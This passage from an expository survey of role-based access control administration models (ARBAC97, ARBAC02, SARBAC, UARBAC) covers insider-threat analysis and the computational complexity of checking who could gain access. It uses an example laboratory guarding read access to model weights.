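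Oh and Sandhu conclude that the leak to QL no longer occurs, because Alice can't take permissions from PL1. But QL still inherits whatever she attaches to QE1, and she can attach anything in @PJ1. IT might well file read_weights under PJ1, since only that project's lead needs it. Alice could then attach it to QE1, giving it to QL, or to E1, giving it to every engineer on the project. If IT files it directly under ED, only the DSO and the SSO can attach it to a role. So the protection depends on where IT files the permission, and the person filing it may not think of that as granting access.

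Administrative rules are easy to get wrong. Both papers add two rules meant to stop Alice from attaching the same permission to PE1 and QE1, but these have no effect because her broader rule, @PJ1 to [E1, PL1), already authorises both assignments.

### New links between roles

The 2002 paper left RRA97 unchanged. In 2006, Oh and colleagues added a test for new links in the hierarchy, based on where the permissions would flow. The pools and role range of a senior administrative role must include those of its juniors. Let UP2 be a junior officer's user pool and UP1 the larger pool of the officer above. If the junior officer adds a link, then

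UP2 → UP2 and UP2 → UP1 are legal,

UP1 → UP2 → UP1 is illegal,

where an arrow means that roles on the right inherit from roles on the left. The same rule applies to permission pools. The illegal pattern contains a legal one, so the ban has to take precedence, although the paper doesn't say so.

In the earlier example, the DSO's role X is senior to QE1 and role Y is junior to PE1. If Alice tries to make QE1 senior to PE1, ARBAC02 refuses, because X would inherit Y's permissions through her project. RRA97 instead stops the DSO from setting up X and Y this way, so that Alice stays free to change the hierarchy within her own range, a protection that ARBAC02 gives up.

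The DSO may legally add a link that carries permissions from the wider pool into Alice's pool. Oh and colleagues call this a risk, because a later link could complete an illegal path. The system must therefore check every path that a new link would complete.

### Human resources, IT and security

In ARBAC02, security administrators can assign to roles only the people and permissions in the pools. Human resources and IT decide what goes into the pools, a step that Oh and Sandhu assume happens outside the model. For access to model weights, those decisions matter as much as the role assignments.

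The example laboratory could work this way with two units: Research, and Serving, for the engineers who run the models. Human resources has filed Maya under Research and Tomas under Serving, and IT has filed read_weights under Serving. One security administrator holds these rules:

| Regular role | Users may come from | Permissions may come from |
|---|---|---|
| Research | @Research | @Research |
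| WeightRead | @Serving | @Serving |

The administrator has attached read_weights to WeightRead, added Tomas to it, and put Maya in the role Research. Nobody acting alone can give Maya access. Human resources can move her to Serving but can't add her to WeightRead. IT can file read_weights under Research but can't attach it to the role. The administrator can't add Maya to WeightRead or attach read_weights to the role Research without a change to the pools.

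Now suppose one person controls two of the three:

- With human resources and role assignment, that person moves Maya to Serving and adds her to WeightRead.
- With IT and role assignment, that person files read_weights under Research and attaches it to the role Research. Maya can read the weights, and so can every other researcher.
- With human resources and IT, that person can prepare either route but can't finish it, since neither job includes changing roles. The security administrator still has to act, and may do so without suspicion if the only check is whether Maya is in the right unit.

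Both combinations that work include the security administrator's power, so the laboratory should above all keep that job separate from the other two. Restoring the clearance requirement, so that WeightRead takes only users who meet @Serving ∧ Cleared, blocks the first combination as long as somebody else controls Cleared. It doesn't block the second, which works without adding anyone to WeightRead.

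Splitting the administrator's job helps with both. When Oh and colleagues apply their pools to another kind of access control, they show some officers with only a user pool and others with only a permission pool. If the laboratory had one officer for users and another for permissions, there would be four jobs, including human resources and IT, and six ways to pair them. Only two pairs could give Maya access: human resources with the user officer, and IT with the permission officer.

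The split has limits. The user officer can add anybody in Serving to WeightRead without asking anyone, so a review of who could soon read the weights has to cover the whole unit. As in ARBAC97, losing eligibility doesn't end a grant, so if human resources moves Tomas out of Serving, he stays in WeightRead. If IT both files the permissions and runs the storage, it may be able to copy the weight file to a place that researchers can already read, and no rule about roles would prevent that.

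### Administrative scope

ARBAC02 still needs somebody to write down each officer's range of roles. In *Administrative Scope*, Jason Crampton and George Loizou calculate it from the hierarchy instead. Crampton (2005), in *Understanding and Developing Role-Based Administrative Models*, gives the simpler form of the definition. The scope of a role r is

σ(r) = {s ≤ r : every role t ≥ s has t ≤ r or t ≥ r}.

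A role s is in r's scope if every path upwards from s goes through r, so a change to s can't affect any role that is neither above nor below r.

In a hierarchy where Director is senior to Lead and Lead is senior to WeightRead, WeightRead is in Lead's scope because every role above it is either Lead or senior to Lead. If the director then creates a role Audit, junior to Director and senior to WeightRead, WeightRead drops out of Lead's scope because Audit is neither senior nor junior to Lead. Only Director still has WeightRead in its scope. Once a second group depends on a role, control of it moves up to somebody who is over both groups. SARBAC treats the department's role X in the same way. The DSO may create X, but Alice then loses control of QE1, so she can't add the harmful link, though the DSO can.

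SARBAC, the full model, adds an admin-authority relation, which places administrative roles above regular ones. PSO1, for example, controls PL1 and so has PL1's scope. A second relation lists the roles that a user must hold before joining a given role. An administrator a may add user u to role r if r is in a's scope and u holds all the roles in at least one entry for r. An entry such as (WeightRead, {Research, Cleared}) would apply to every administrator, whereas a condition in URA97 belongs to a particular administrative role. SARBAC conditions cannot require that a user lack a role, so an organisation has to declare mutual exclusions separately.

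An administrator can get around this protection. They may add an entry for any role in scope, provided that every role the entry lists is also in scope. An empty list always passes this test, and every user satisfies it, so the administrator could add (WeightRead, ∅) and then add Maya to WeightRead.

Permissions work the same way, with worse results. An administrator with Research in scope could add an empty entry for it and then give it any permission in the system, including read_weights, without any authority over WeightRead. Crampton and Loizou left it to later work to determine how far permissions can spread under their model.

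They show that SARBAC is more permissive about changes to the hierarchy. Of the 13 changes they tried on the engineering department, ARBAC97 allows two and SARBAC allows 11. They consider all 13 reasonable, and conclude that ARBAC97's hierarchy rules are unlikely to be of practical use. A developer has less reason to see a refusal as a fault when the change affects one of the few roles that give access to model weights.

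Crampton later ranked such models by how much one administrator's changes to the role hierarchy may disturb the part another administrator manages. SARBAC's hierarchy rules are the most permissive, and ARBAC97's are among the most restrictive. Even under SARBAC's rules, a role can never enlarge its own scope by changing the hierarchy, though it can shrink that scope by accident. Crampton's strictest rules also stop senior administrators from rearranging a junior's part of the hierarchy, so a department head could not rearrange the roles around WeightRead if a junior administrator were responsible for them.

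### Territory and the organisation chart

Li and Mao (2007), in *Administration in Role-Based Access Control*, argue that an administrator's territory should not depend on the role hierarchy. A hierarchy exists to share permissions, whereas territory usually follows the structure of the organisation. For example, a territory might be all the roles in one branch of a bank, and those roles may be unconnected in the hierarchy. Li and Mao take this point from experience with commercial systems, reported by Kern, Schaad and Moffett (2003) in *An Administration Concept for the Enterprise Role-Based Access Control Model*.

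The difficulty is hard to see in the engineering department, because a single role at the top inherits from all the others. Many real hierarchies have one general role at the bottom and more specialised roles branching out above it. Such a hierarchy contains no encapsulated ranges, and no role has any other role in its scope. If a hospital wants a role for its head of cardiology, senior to Cardiologist, the cardiology division's own administrator should be able to create it, but under ARBAC97 and SARBAC only the top officer can. Li and Mao cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles, too many for one officer to manage.

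In SARBAC, the top officer may place an administrative role directly above any regular role, even one unconnected to others. This would work for WeightRead, which has no links to other roles in the example laboratory, but someone has to list such roles one at a time.

Li and Mao also object that undoing a change may not restore the earlier state, because SARBAC, like ARBAC97, keeps the relationships that a deleted link implied. Suppose Architect is senior to Engineer, and a developer makes Engineer senior to WeightRead for the week before a release. After an administrator deletes that link, the architects can still read the weights. UARBAC stores only explicitly added links, so deleting the temporary link ends the architects' access too.

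One of their criticisms of SARBAC is weaker. They say that PSO1 unexpectedly loses control of E1 if it deletes PL1, because E1 is not in the scope of either PE1 or QE1 alone. But under the 2003 definition, scope depends on all the roles PSO1 controls, taken together, and E1 stays in PSO1's scope in Crampton and Loizou's table of results.

### Two permissions for every grant

In UARBAC, a permission has the form [class, object, mode]. If w is the weight file, [file, w, read] allows its holder to read it. Users and roles are objects too. Users have the modes *empower* and *admin*, and roles have *grant*, *empower* and *admin*. Every grant requires authority over the thing granted and authority over the recipient. The four ways to give somebody read access then look like this:

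| Change | What the administrator must hold |
|---|---|
| Add Maya to WeightRead | grant over WeightRead, empower over Maya |
| Attach [file, w, read] to Research | admin over w, empower over Research |
| Make Research senior to WeightRead | grant over WeightRead, empower over Research |
| Give another role the power to grant WeightRead | admin over WeightRead, empower over that role |

Li and Mao took some of this from the Oracle database, where anyone who controls a permission can give it to any role. They find this more natural than the approach of ARBAC97 and SARBAC, which focus on authority over the role that receives the permission. But Oracle limits how many roles a user can have active at login, so anyone able to create roles could create a great many, grant them to everybody, and lock the other users out. Requiring authority over the recipient makes this attack harder.

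UARBAC helps protect weights because nobody can attach [file, w, read] to any role without authority over the file itself, however many roles they control. It doesn't provide two-person approval, though, because the same administrator must have authority over both the file and the role. Wedde and Lischka's *Cooperative role-based administration* (2003) describes a model in which a decision may need a quorum of administrators or be open to a veto.

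Li and Mao suggest keeping administrators out of the roles they manage by denying them the "empower" permission over themselves. The organisation would also have to deny them that permission over every role they hold, since otherwise they could gain access by making one of those roles senior to WeightRead. They could still add a colleague to WeightRead.

The basic model requires somebody to list the objects each administrator controls. An extension, UARBAC^P, gives objects attributes such as an organisation unit, so that one permission can cover, for example, every role in a bank's Hamburg branch. Moving Maya from the Research unit to Serving then requires admin permission over her in Research and permission to create users in Serving. In ARBAC02, human resources would make this move outside the model, where no rule governs it.

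### What each model leaves to the top officer

The four models answer the same request in different ways:

| Model | To add user u to role r | To attach permission p to role r |
|---|---|---|
| ARBAC97 | A rule for the administrator covers r, and u holds the required roles | A rule covers r, and the required roles have p |
| ARBAC02 | As in ARBAC97, but u may need to be in a certain unit | As in ARBAC97, but p may need to be in a certain unit |
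| SARBAC | r is in the administrator's scope, and u holds the roles listed for r | r is in scope, and the roles listed for r have p |
| UARBAC | The administrator has grant over r and empower over u | The administrator has admin over p's object and empower over r |

Under ARBAC02, as under ARBAC97, the top officer appoints the administrators and writes the rules. SARBAC lets lower administrators appoint others and change the conditions for the roles in their scope, so the top officer has less routine work. But somebody has to hold the first administrative role, and that person remains responsible for any roles in nobody else's scope.

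In basic UARBAC, the top officer's role starts with every permission over whole classes of objects, including the power to grant any role to any user, and only that role can give such permissions to others. UARBAC^P also lets other administrators with sufficient authority delegate these class-wide permissions. In both versions, someone with admin over WeightRead can give the same power to any role over which they have empower, and members of that role may be able to pass it on again. The number of people able to grant access to the weights can therefore grow without any decision by the top officer, unless only that officer has admin over both WeightRead and the weight file.

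## Can an administrator who controls role assignment reach any permission?

An administrator who may add any user to any role, without conditions, can give out every permission that some role holds. In RBAC96 a user can exercise a permission if one of their roles has or inherits it, so the administrator can grant the permission in one step by adding somebody to a role that has it.

An administrator who controls only role assignment still faces two limits. They can't reach a permission that no role holds, because assigning users to roles doesn't add permissions to those roles. And if the organisation has declared two roles mutually exclusive, the administrator can't put one user in both, though two cooperating users could each take one. Neither limit does much to protect model weights, because reading a weight file takes a single permission, and some role has to hold that permission if the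 laboratory wants anyone to read the file.

Under ARBAC97, the answer depends on the rules. Alice, the security officer for project 1 in the engineering department, may add anyone in ED to E1, PE1 or QE1. She can therefore reach any permission those roles hold or inherit, but not one that only PL1 or DIR holds. An administrator who controls a role may also be unable to add a particular person to it. At the example laboratory, only the holder of PlatformAdmin may add users to WeightRead, but this administrator can't add Maya because she isn't in Cleared. The holder of PlatformAdmin could easily add her with help from the holder of SecurityOffice. The protection therefore depends on how many administrators would have to cooperate.

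### Trusted people, insiders and everyone else

Jha, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Security Analysis and Administrative Insider Threat Assessment in Role-Based Access Control*, turned this question into two exact problems. They describe an access system by its current state and the actions that can change it, and record who initiates each action. In their version of URA97, the actions add a user to a role or remove one. A state is *reachable* if some permitted sequence of actions leads to it. A *query* is a yes-or-no question about a state, such as whether Bob is in WeightRead. A "yes" usually means the state is one the organisation wants to prevent.

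The *security analysis problem* divides people into those the organisation trusts and everyone else. Write A for the set of all people, A_T for the trusted ones, γ for the current state, ψ for the permitted actions and q for the query. The problem (A_T, γ, ψ, q) asks:

Can the people in A − A_T take the system from γ to a state in which q is true?

"Trusted" here means only that the analysis assumes these people initiate no actions, because the organisation has chosen not to examine the threat they pose. If the answer is no, the organisation is relying only on the people in A_T to prevent the forbidden state. *Toward Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, a later version of the work by Jha, Li and colleagues, describes the goal as helping administrators understand exactly whom they are trusting.

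Most administrators are neither fully trusted nor fully untrusted. They have legitimate privileges, and the organisation wants to know what they could do with them. The *administrative insider threat assessment problem* therefore adds a set of insiders, A_I, and a number k. Everyone who is neither trusted nor an insider is untrusted and belongs to A_U. The problem (A_T, A_I, k, γ, ψ, q) asks:

Can some set M of k insiders, together with the people in A_U, take the system from γ to a state in which q is true?

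If the answer is no, at least k + 1 insiders would have to take part. A company that wants at least two administrators involved whenever an ordinary employee becomes a manager can ask the question with k = 1, and a "no" means the requirement is met. The number k limits only insiders, and any number of untrusted people may help. This is cautious because the untrusted people include whoever wants the access.

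The two problems are closely related. With no insiders and k = 0, the second becomes the first. An analyst can also solve the second by taking each group of k insiders in turn, treating the other insiders as trusted, and solving the first. (How much computing this takes is a separate matter.)

### Three administrators at a bank

Jha and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a bank branch, loosely based on a case study of a real one. The bank would like each employee to have one job role, but it has to allow exceptions. Accountants may stand in as cashiers when the retail department is busy. Some cashiers may also act as personal loan officers, but the bank wants at least three administrators to be involved before anyone gets this combination.

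The bank has three administrators, each with a different administrative role.

| Administrator | May add | To |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, human resources | anyone | Employee |
| Alice, human resources | a user who meets Employee ∧ ¬Loan Officer | Accountant |
| Andy, retail | a user who meets Accountant ∧ ¬Loan Officer | Cashier, Teller or Retail Manager |
| Adam, loans | a user who meets Employee ∧ ¬Accountant | Loan Officer, Commercial Loan Officer or Personal Loan Officer |

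Each administrator may also remove users from the roles in their own rows. Accountant, Cashier and Teller are senior to Employee, and the two specialised loan roles are senior to Loan Officer. Constraints stop anyone from holding more than two of Cashier, Teller, Accountant and Loan Officer, from holding both specialised loan roles, or from holding more than one of the three administrative roles.

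Bob starts with no roles. The shortest route to both Cashier and Personal Loan Officer has five steps:

| Step | Action | Why the system allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice adds Bob to Employee | The rule has no condition |
| 2 | Alice adds Bob to Accountant | He is an employee and not a loan officer |
| 3 | Andy adds Bob to Cashier | He is an accountant and not a loan officer |
| 4 | Alice removes Bob from Accountant | She may remove anyone from that role |
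| 5 | Adam adds Bob to Personal Loan Officer | He is an employee and not an accountant |

Bob can't get the second role until the fourth step removes him from Accountant. Andy's rule requires him to be an accountant when he becomes a cashier, and Adam's requires him not to be one when he becomes a personal loan officer. Doing Adam's step first wouldn't help, because a personal loan officer inherits membership in Loan Officer, which disqualifies Bob from both Accountant and Cashier. Even if Adam's rule had no condition about accountants, the bank's cap would stop him from adding Bob before the fourth step, because Bob would then hold three of the four capped roles.

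The fourth step works because URA97 checks a prerequisite condition only when an administrator makes an assignment, so Bob remains a cashier after he stops being an accountant. If the bank had declared a constraint that every cashier must also be an accountant, Alice could not have removed him from Accountant while he was a cashier, and he could never have held both jobs. An auditor who looks only at additions would miss this removal, which seems to reduce what Bob can do.

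Nobody can replace any of the three, because only Andy can make Bob a cashier, only Adam can make him a personal loan officer, and only Alice can put him in Accountant and take him out again. If all three are insiders and nobody is trusted, the answer is no for k = 2 and yes for k = 3, as the bank intended.

That count assumes Bob starts with no roles. Suppose Bob was an accountant who helped out as a cashier last winter. He changed jobs, Alice removed him from Accountant, and nobody thought to remove him from Cashier. Adam, acting alone, can now make him a personal loan officer. All three administrators will have helped give Bob the two roles, but two of them acted months earlier and for good reasons.

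The later version of the paper has a simpler bank, in which nobody may be both a cashier and a loan officer, and changing from one job to the other should involve at least two administrators. Jha and colleagues need all three administrators to move Carl from Cashier to Loan Officer. Andy removes him from Cashier, Alice adds him to Employee, and Adam adds him to Loan Officer. Alice has to act because Carl was an employee only through his role as cashier, so he lost that membership when Andy removed him. If somebody had also assigned him to Employee directly, which would have given him no extra permissions, two administrators would have been enough.

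Rules like these are hard to check by reading. In the first bank, the system would reject every attempt by Andy to promote an accountant to retail manager, even though his rule appears to allow it. Retail Manager is senior to Cashier and Teller, so the new manager would hold three of the four capped roles. No other rule covers the role, so nobody could ever become retail manager. Somebody would soon complain about this mistake because it keeps people out, but a mistake that let people in could go unnoticed for much longer.

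### Counting insiders at the laboratory

Suppose Bob is a new employee at the example laboratory and is only in Staff. The four administrators are the insiders, nobody is trusted, and the query is whether Bob is in WeightRead. Only the holder of PlatformAdmin can add him to WeightRead, and only if he is in both Research and Cleared. Only the holder of ProjectAdmin can add him to Research, and only the holder of SecurityOffice can add him to Cleared. The minimum number of insiders needed is therefore three.

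Small additions to PlatformAdmin's powers change this number. In each row below, PlatformAdmin keeps its original rule for WeightRead.

| Additional power for PlatformAdmin | Fewest insiders needed | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | Bob |
| add Staff members to Research | 2 | Bob |
| add Staff members to Research and to Cleared | 1 | Bob |
| attach read_weights to Research | 1 | every researcher |
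| make Research senior to WeightRead | 1 | every researcher |

If the holder of PlatformAdmin could assign Research, they would need help only from the holder of SecurityOffice, and if they could assign Cleared as well, they would need no help. The laboratory might hand over these powers to save time, reasoning that the platform team knows who is working on what. The rules would still require Research ∧ Cleared, but the same person could satisfy both parts.

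The last two rows show more damaging powers, although neither assigns anyone to a role. A single edit lets every researcher, including Maya, read the weights. Bob is only in Staff, so he can't read them until the holder of ProjectAdmin adds him to Research. Bob therefore needs two insiders to act, while Maya needs one.

An analysis of role assignment alone would miss both edits. Jha and colleagues study only the part of ARBAC97 that adds users to roles and removes them. They assume that trusted people make all changes to roles' permissions and to the hierarchy, and check the consequences of each change first. If the laboratory omits PlatformAdmin's power over permissions from its analysis, it will conclude that Maya needs help from two insiders, the holders of SecurityOffice and PlatformAdmin, when one is enough.

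The choice of query also matters. Jha and colleagues suggest checking whether someone can obtain a permission by finding the roles that grant it, then asking whether the person can join one of them. At the laboratory, the query is whether Maya can join WeightRead. This works as long as roles' permissions stay the same. If somebody attaches read_weights to Research, Maya can read the weights without joining WeightRead, but the answer is still no. If somebody instead changes the hierarchy so that she inherits membership in WeightRead, the answer becomes yes.

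### What the count leaves out

Bob needs help from three insiders. Maya needs only two because she is already in Research. A colleague who is in both Research and Cleared, but whose job doesn't involve the weights, needs only the holder of PlatformAdmin. Someone with no roles needs all four administrators. If the laboratory wants a single figure, it should use the lowest number among all the people it wants to keep out, which will often be one.

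The number also assumes that four different people hold the four administrative roles. If the holder of ProjectAdmin covers for SecurityOffice during a holiday, two people can give Bob access, although no rule has changed. The bank prevents this by forbidding anyone to hold two administrative roles, but the laboratory has no such constraint. Even the bank's constraint fails if someone has two accounts, and the analysis would then count that person as two insiders.

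The number also does not measure how many people would have to be dishonest. The analysis assumes that trusted people initiate nothing, but honest administrators add people to roles every day. If Bob has a plausible reason to join Research, the holder of ProjectAdmin will add him, and if he passes the security check, the holder of SecurityOffice will add him to Cleared. A dishonest holder of PlatformAdmin can wait until both have done so. To account for this routine work, the analyst can start with Bob already in Research and Cleared, which reduces the number to one.

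The insiders can also make the grant harder to notice afterwards. Suppose the holder of SecurityOffice adds Bob to Cleared, the holder of PlatformAdmin adds him to WeightRead, and the holder of SecurityOffice then removes him from Cleared. Bob keeps his access, because removing him from Cleared doesn't remove him from WeightRead, but later lists of cleared staff don't include him. The laboratory would find him only by comparing the members of the two roles or by reading the log.

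An administrator may also be a program. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato, in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control*, point out that a person can exploit such programs to make the necessary changes without anyone else colluding. If the laboratory automated ProjectAdmin so that anyone in Staff who filled in a form joined Research, Bob would need only two people. The program would reliably enforce the written condition but wouldn't judge whether Bob should be in Research.

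Jha and colleagues observe that role assignment in the Oracle database has no prerequisite conditions. If the laboratory relied on Oracle's own controls, whoever could grant WeightRead could grant it to Bob on his first day, regardless of the other administrators' decisions about Research and Cleared.

### Adding oneself

So far the administrators have added somebody else. URA97 also lets them add themselves. Write assign(u, v, r) for the action in which user u adds user v to role r. In the version that Jha and colleagues define, it succeeds if and only if three conditions hold:

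- v is not already an explicit member of r;
- there is a rule (a, c, Z) in can_assign such that u is in the administrative role a, v meets the condition c, and r is in Z;
- v's roles, with r and its juniors added, satisfy every constraint.

The definition lets u and v be any users, and none of these conditions requires them to be different people. The original wording of Sandhu and colleagues doesn't require this either, since a member of the administrative role may assign "a user" whose current roles satisfy the condition, and the administrator is a user.

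Suppose Priya holds PlatformAdmin and is also in Research and Cleared, as a platform engineer well might be. She can add herself to WeightRead, and the system will record an assignment that complied with every rule.

The laboratory can block this with a constraint that nobody may hold both PlatformAdmin and WeightRead. The definitions of Jha and colleagues allow this, since the bank already has a constraint on administrative roles. When Priya tries to add herself, the third condition fails. She can still add a friend who is in Research and Cleared, and because the friend is not an insider, the number of insiders needed stays at one. The constraint therefore forces her to find a helper, so a second person knows what happened.

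URA97 limits what Priya can gain this way. Its rules cover assignment to regular roles only, so she can give herself permission to read the weights, but she can't assign herself to SecurityOffice or increase her power to grant access.

### Administrators who appoint administrators

Under this limit, called *separate administration*, no administrator can use the can_assign or can_revoke rules to change who holds an administrative role. ARBAC97 has this limit because its administrative roles are a separate set that only the chief security officer controls. The limit also makes the counting above much simpler, because the administrators stay the same and an analyst checking whether Bob can reach WeightRead has to follow only Bob's roles.

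Real organisations often don't keep administration separate. In *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control without Separate Administration*, Yang, Gofman and colleagues give the example of a university where a department chair may appoint any member of the faculty to the admissions committee, and the committee may make anyone a student. No rule lets the chair admit students directly, but a chair who is also in the faculty can appoint themselves to the committee and then admit anyone, or can appoint a cooperative colleague. Ferrara and colleagues add that ordinary employees now administer many things, such as their own files and rooms, and can give others administrative power over them. They name SARBAC and UARBAC, from the previous section, as models that don't assume separate administration.

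The laboratory could slip into the same position while arranging cover for absences. Suppose it adds one rule, which lets PlatformAdmin appoint any member of Staff to ProjectAdmin or SecurityOffice. The rules for Research, Cleared and WeightRead stay as they were. Priya, who is in Staff, can now do the following:

1. She appoints herself to ProjectAdmin.
2. She appoints herself to SecurityOffice.
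3. As ProjectAdmin, she adds Bob to Research.
4. As SecurityOffice, she adds Bob to Cleared.
5. As PlatformAdmin, she adds Bob to WeightRead.

Bob now needs one insider instead of three. Forbidding anyone to hold two administrative roles would not raise that number back to three. Priya could appoint Bob to ProjectAdmin and his friend Carol to SecurityOffice. Bob would add himself to Research, Carol would add him to Cleared, and Priya would finish as before. Because Bob and Carol had no administrative powers at the start of the analysis, they count as untrusted people who may help, and Priya is still the only insider.

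An analyst therefore has to consider everyone who could become an administrator as well as the current administrators. Chains of appointments can be long, but Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in a system with m administrative roles, if anybody can be put into a target role, it can be done by changing the roles of at most m + 1 people. One is the person who ends up in the target role. The others are needed only to fill administrative roles that the plan requires and nobody else holds at the time, and one person for each administrative role is enough. The laboratory has four administrative roles, so a plan never has to change the roles of more than five people, however many people the laboratory employs.

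Appointments can also be safe, in that they make no new access state reachable. Yang and colleagues describe a condition, from earlier work, under which an administrator may appoint people only to administrative roles that are the same as, or junior to, the role that authorises the appointment. The new administrator can then do only what the appointing administrator could already do. If Priya could appoint deputies only to PlatformAdmin, Bob would still need three insiders. The rule for covering absences breaks this condition because ProjectAdmin and SecurityOffice are not junior to PlatformAdmin.

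Deputies add risk even under this condition. Each one is another person who can take the last step for anybody already in Research and Cleared, and who may be able to appoint more deputies.

### The person who can edit the rules

All these numbers depend on the rules staying the same. In ARBAC97 only the chief security officer can change can_assign and can_revoke, and Jha and colleagues adopt this assumption. Their state includes the rules and the constraints, but no action in their model changes them. The chief security officer is therefore in effect always trusted, whether or not the analyst lists them as trusted.

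If the laboratory takes the officer out of that group, the answer is one for every person and every permission. The officer could take the PlatformAdmin role, remove the condition from its rule, add Bob to WeightRead, and put the condition back. The rules would then be the same as before. Bob would be in WeightRead without being in Research or Cleared, but the same might be true of someone who had joined properly and later changed jobs.

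Splitting the officer's job only slightly raises the number of people needed to gain access to the weights. If one person may edit can_assign but may not appoint administrators or assign anybody to a role, that person can still write a rule that lets Onboarding add anyone to WeightRead. The editor then needs only the cooperation of Onboarding's holder, the administrator with the least authority over the weights. Two people would be enough, and neither had any say in who reads the weights under the original rules.

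An honest editor can also reduce the number of insiders needed. If security checks are taking weeks and a release is close, the officer may drop Cleared from PlatformAdmin's condition until the backlog is gone. Bob then needs two insiders instead of three, and Maya needs one instead of two, even though no role's membership has changed. Jha and colleagues assume that trusted people check the consequences before they change permissions or the hierarchy, and that assumption would have to cover edits to the rules as well.

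Someone with no administrative role may also have the power to edit the rules, as the database administrator does in Sandhu and Bhamidipati's Oracle version of URA97. An analysis that counts only holders of administrative roles as insiders would leave that person out.

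## Can a program check in advance who could obtain access?

A program can check in advance who could obtain access if it has the administrative rules, the current role memberships and a list of the people who might misuse their powers. For the example laboratory, the check is short enough to do by hand on one sheet of paper. For a large organisation it can take impractically long, and the time depends more on the kinds of rule in force than on the number of employees.

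People can't reliably work out who could obtain access by reading the rules. Yang and colleagues tested their methods on a university's policy with 32 roles. After they wrote out the effects of the role hierarchy as separate rules, the policy had 329 rules for adding people to roles and 78 for removing them. Administrators can apply these in any order, so there are more than 67 million sequences of three rules. Each rule may look sensible on its own. In *Symbolic reachability analysis for parameterized administrative role-based access control*, Stoller, Yang and colleagues (2010) say people misjudge such policies because they overlook sequences of changes by different administrators and forget what the role hierarchy adds to a rule. According to Jha and colleagues, administrators are often reluctant to change access settings because they aren't confident that the result will do what they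 want.

### The safety question

Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman posed the problem for operating systems in 1976. They modelled a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. Commands add and delete rights, and can also create new rows and columns. The *safety* question is whether some sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell where it doesn't belong. They proved this question *undecidable*, meaning no program can answer it correctly for every such system. The table can keep growing, so a program that has found no leak so far can't always tell whether it would find one by searching further.

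With fixed rules and a fixed set of roles, ARBAC97 has only finitely many states, so a program can always determine safety eventually. Some later work reported that safety is undecidable for ARBAC97, but Jha and colleagues trace this to Crampton's 2002 doctoral thesis and a 1999 paper by Munawer and Sandhu, and point out that neither result is about ARBAC97. Crampton's scheme lets administrators change can_assign and can_revoke, the relations that hold the rules, and includes commands like those of Harrison and his co-authors. Munawer and Sandhu's scheme has similar features. In ARBAC97, only the trusted chief security officer can change the rules.

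### How long an answer can take

The simplest question is whether a user, say Bob, can ever hold a particular role. Because administrative roles stay fixed in URA97, a program only has to track Bob's regular roles. With n regular roles, there are up to 2^n combinations he could hold, which is 16 at the laboratory and about 10^30 in an organisation with 100 roles.

The difficulty depends on what the rules contain:

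| Rules | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Conditions with "not", or conditions combined with exclusion constraints; administrators may remove people from roles | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, but nobody may remove people from roles | NP-complete |
| Conditions without "not", and no exclusion constraints | polynomial |
| No conditions; exclusion constraints and removals allowed | polynomial |

A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (as the square or the cube, for example, rather than by doubling with each new role). Here the program needs to remember little more than the combination of roles it is examining. *PSPACE-complete* problems are also as hard as any in that class, and nobody knows a method that solves them quickly in every case. Even the shortest route to a role can take exponentially many steps, because an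 administrator may have to remove and restore the same roles many times before Bob qualifies for the one he wants.

Jha and colleagues proved the problem is this hard by using role rules to simulate a simple computer with limited memory. Bob's roles record the symbol in each memory cell, which cell the computer is reading, and its internal state. Exclusion constraints ensure that each cell holds only one symbol. A short series of role additions and removals carries out one step of the computation, and Bob can join the target role if and only if the computer accepts its input. A fast method that worked for every set of role rules would therefore also quickly predict whether any such computer accepts its input.

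If nobody can be removed from a role, each step gives Bob a role he didn't have, so a route has at most as many steps as there are roles. A program can therefore check any proposed route quickly, which places the problem in the class NP. But finding a route may be slow, because joining one role can disqualify Bob from another, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of roles.

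If a policy has no "not" conditions and no exclusion constraints, gaining a role never disqualifies Bob from anything, so a program can add every role the rules allow without ever undoing a step. Jha and colleagues show that this takes time proportional to the size of the policy if the program treats each rule as a simple logical implication.

If the rules have no conditions, the program removes Bob from every role it can, then checks whether any rule lets him join the target role without breaking a constraint. Role assignment in the Oracle database has no such conditions.

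### The laboratory on paper

None of the laboratory's four rules contains "not", and it has declared no exclusion constraints, so the fast method applies. Suppose that Bob has no roles and that all four administrators might cooperate. The program keeps a list of the roles he could hold and goes through the rules repeatedly until the list stops growing. Taking the rules in the least helpful order, with the one for WeightRead first, it needs three passes:

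| Pass | Rules whose condition Bob meets | Roles he could hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Onboarding | Staff |
| 2 | ProjectAdmin, SecurityOffice | Staff, Research, Cleared |
| 3 | PlatformAdmin | Staff, Research, Cleared, WeightRead |

The program checks four rules in each of three passes, for 12 checks in all, and returns yes. If the laboratory trusts the holder of SecurityOffice, the program leaves out the rule for that role. Bob's list then stops at Staff and Research, and the program returns no. This proves that no sequence of changes by the other three administrators can get Bob into WeightRead.

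To count insiders, the program repeats the calculation for each possible group. When it leaves out each of the four administrators in turn, the answer is no each time, so Bob needs all four. Each run is quick, but an organisation with 40 administrators has 9,880 groups of three to try. In the general case with "not" and constraints, counting insiders is still PSPACE-complete, because a program can try the groups one after another and reuse the same memory.

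The same method can also analyze changes to the permissions each role has, which an analysis of role membership leaves out. Stoller and colleagues observe that rules for attaching permissions to roles have the same structure as rules for adding users to them. Changes to the role hierarchy need different techniques. In the engineering department from the ARBAC97 paper, the program would list the roles that could be given read_weights and, for each user, the roles that user could be given. PE1 would be on both the list for read_weights and the list for anyone in ED, so the program would report the route, described earlier, by which two officers can let the whole department read the weights.

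### Exclusion constraints make checking harder

An exclusion constraint is one of the main protections that role-based access control offers, yet adding one can move a policy from the fast category to the slowest. Suppose the laboratory creates an Audit role and declares that nobody may be in both Audit and Research. It could get the same effect by adding ¬Audit to the rule for Research and ¬Research to the rule for Audit. Because constraints and negative conditions can replace each other, either is enough to make the general problem hard. A program checking the policy can no longer only add roles, because it may have to consider removing Bob from Audit before he can join Research.

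This doesn't matter for a laboratory with five regular roles, because the program can try all 32 combinations, but it could matter for a company with thousands of roles.

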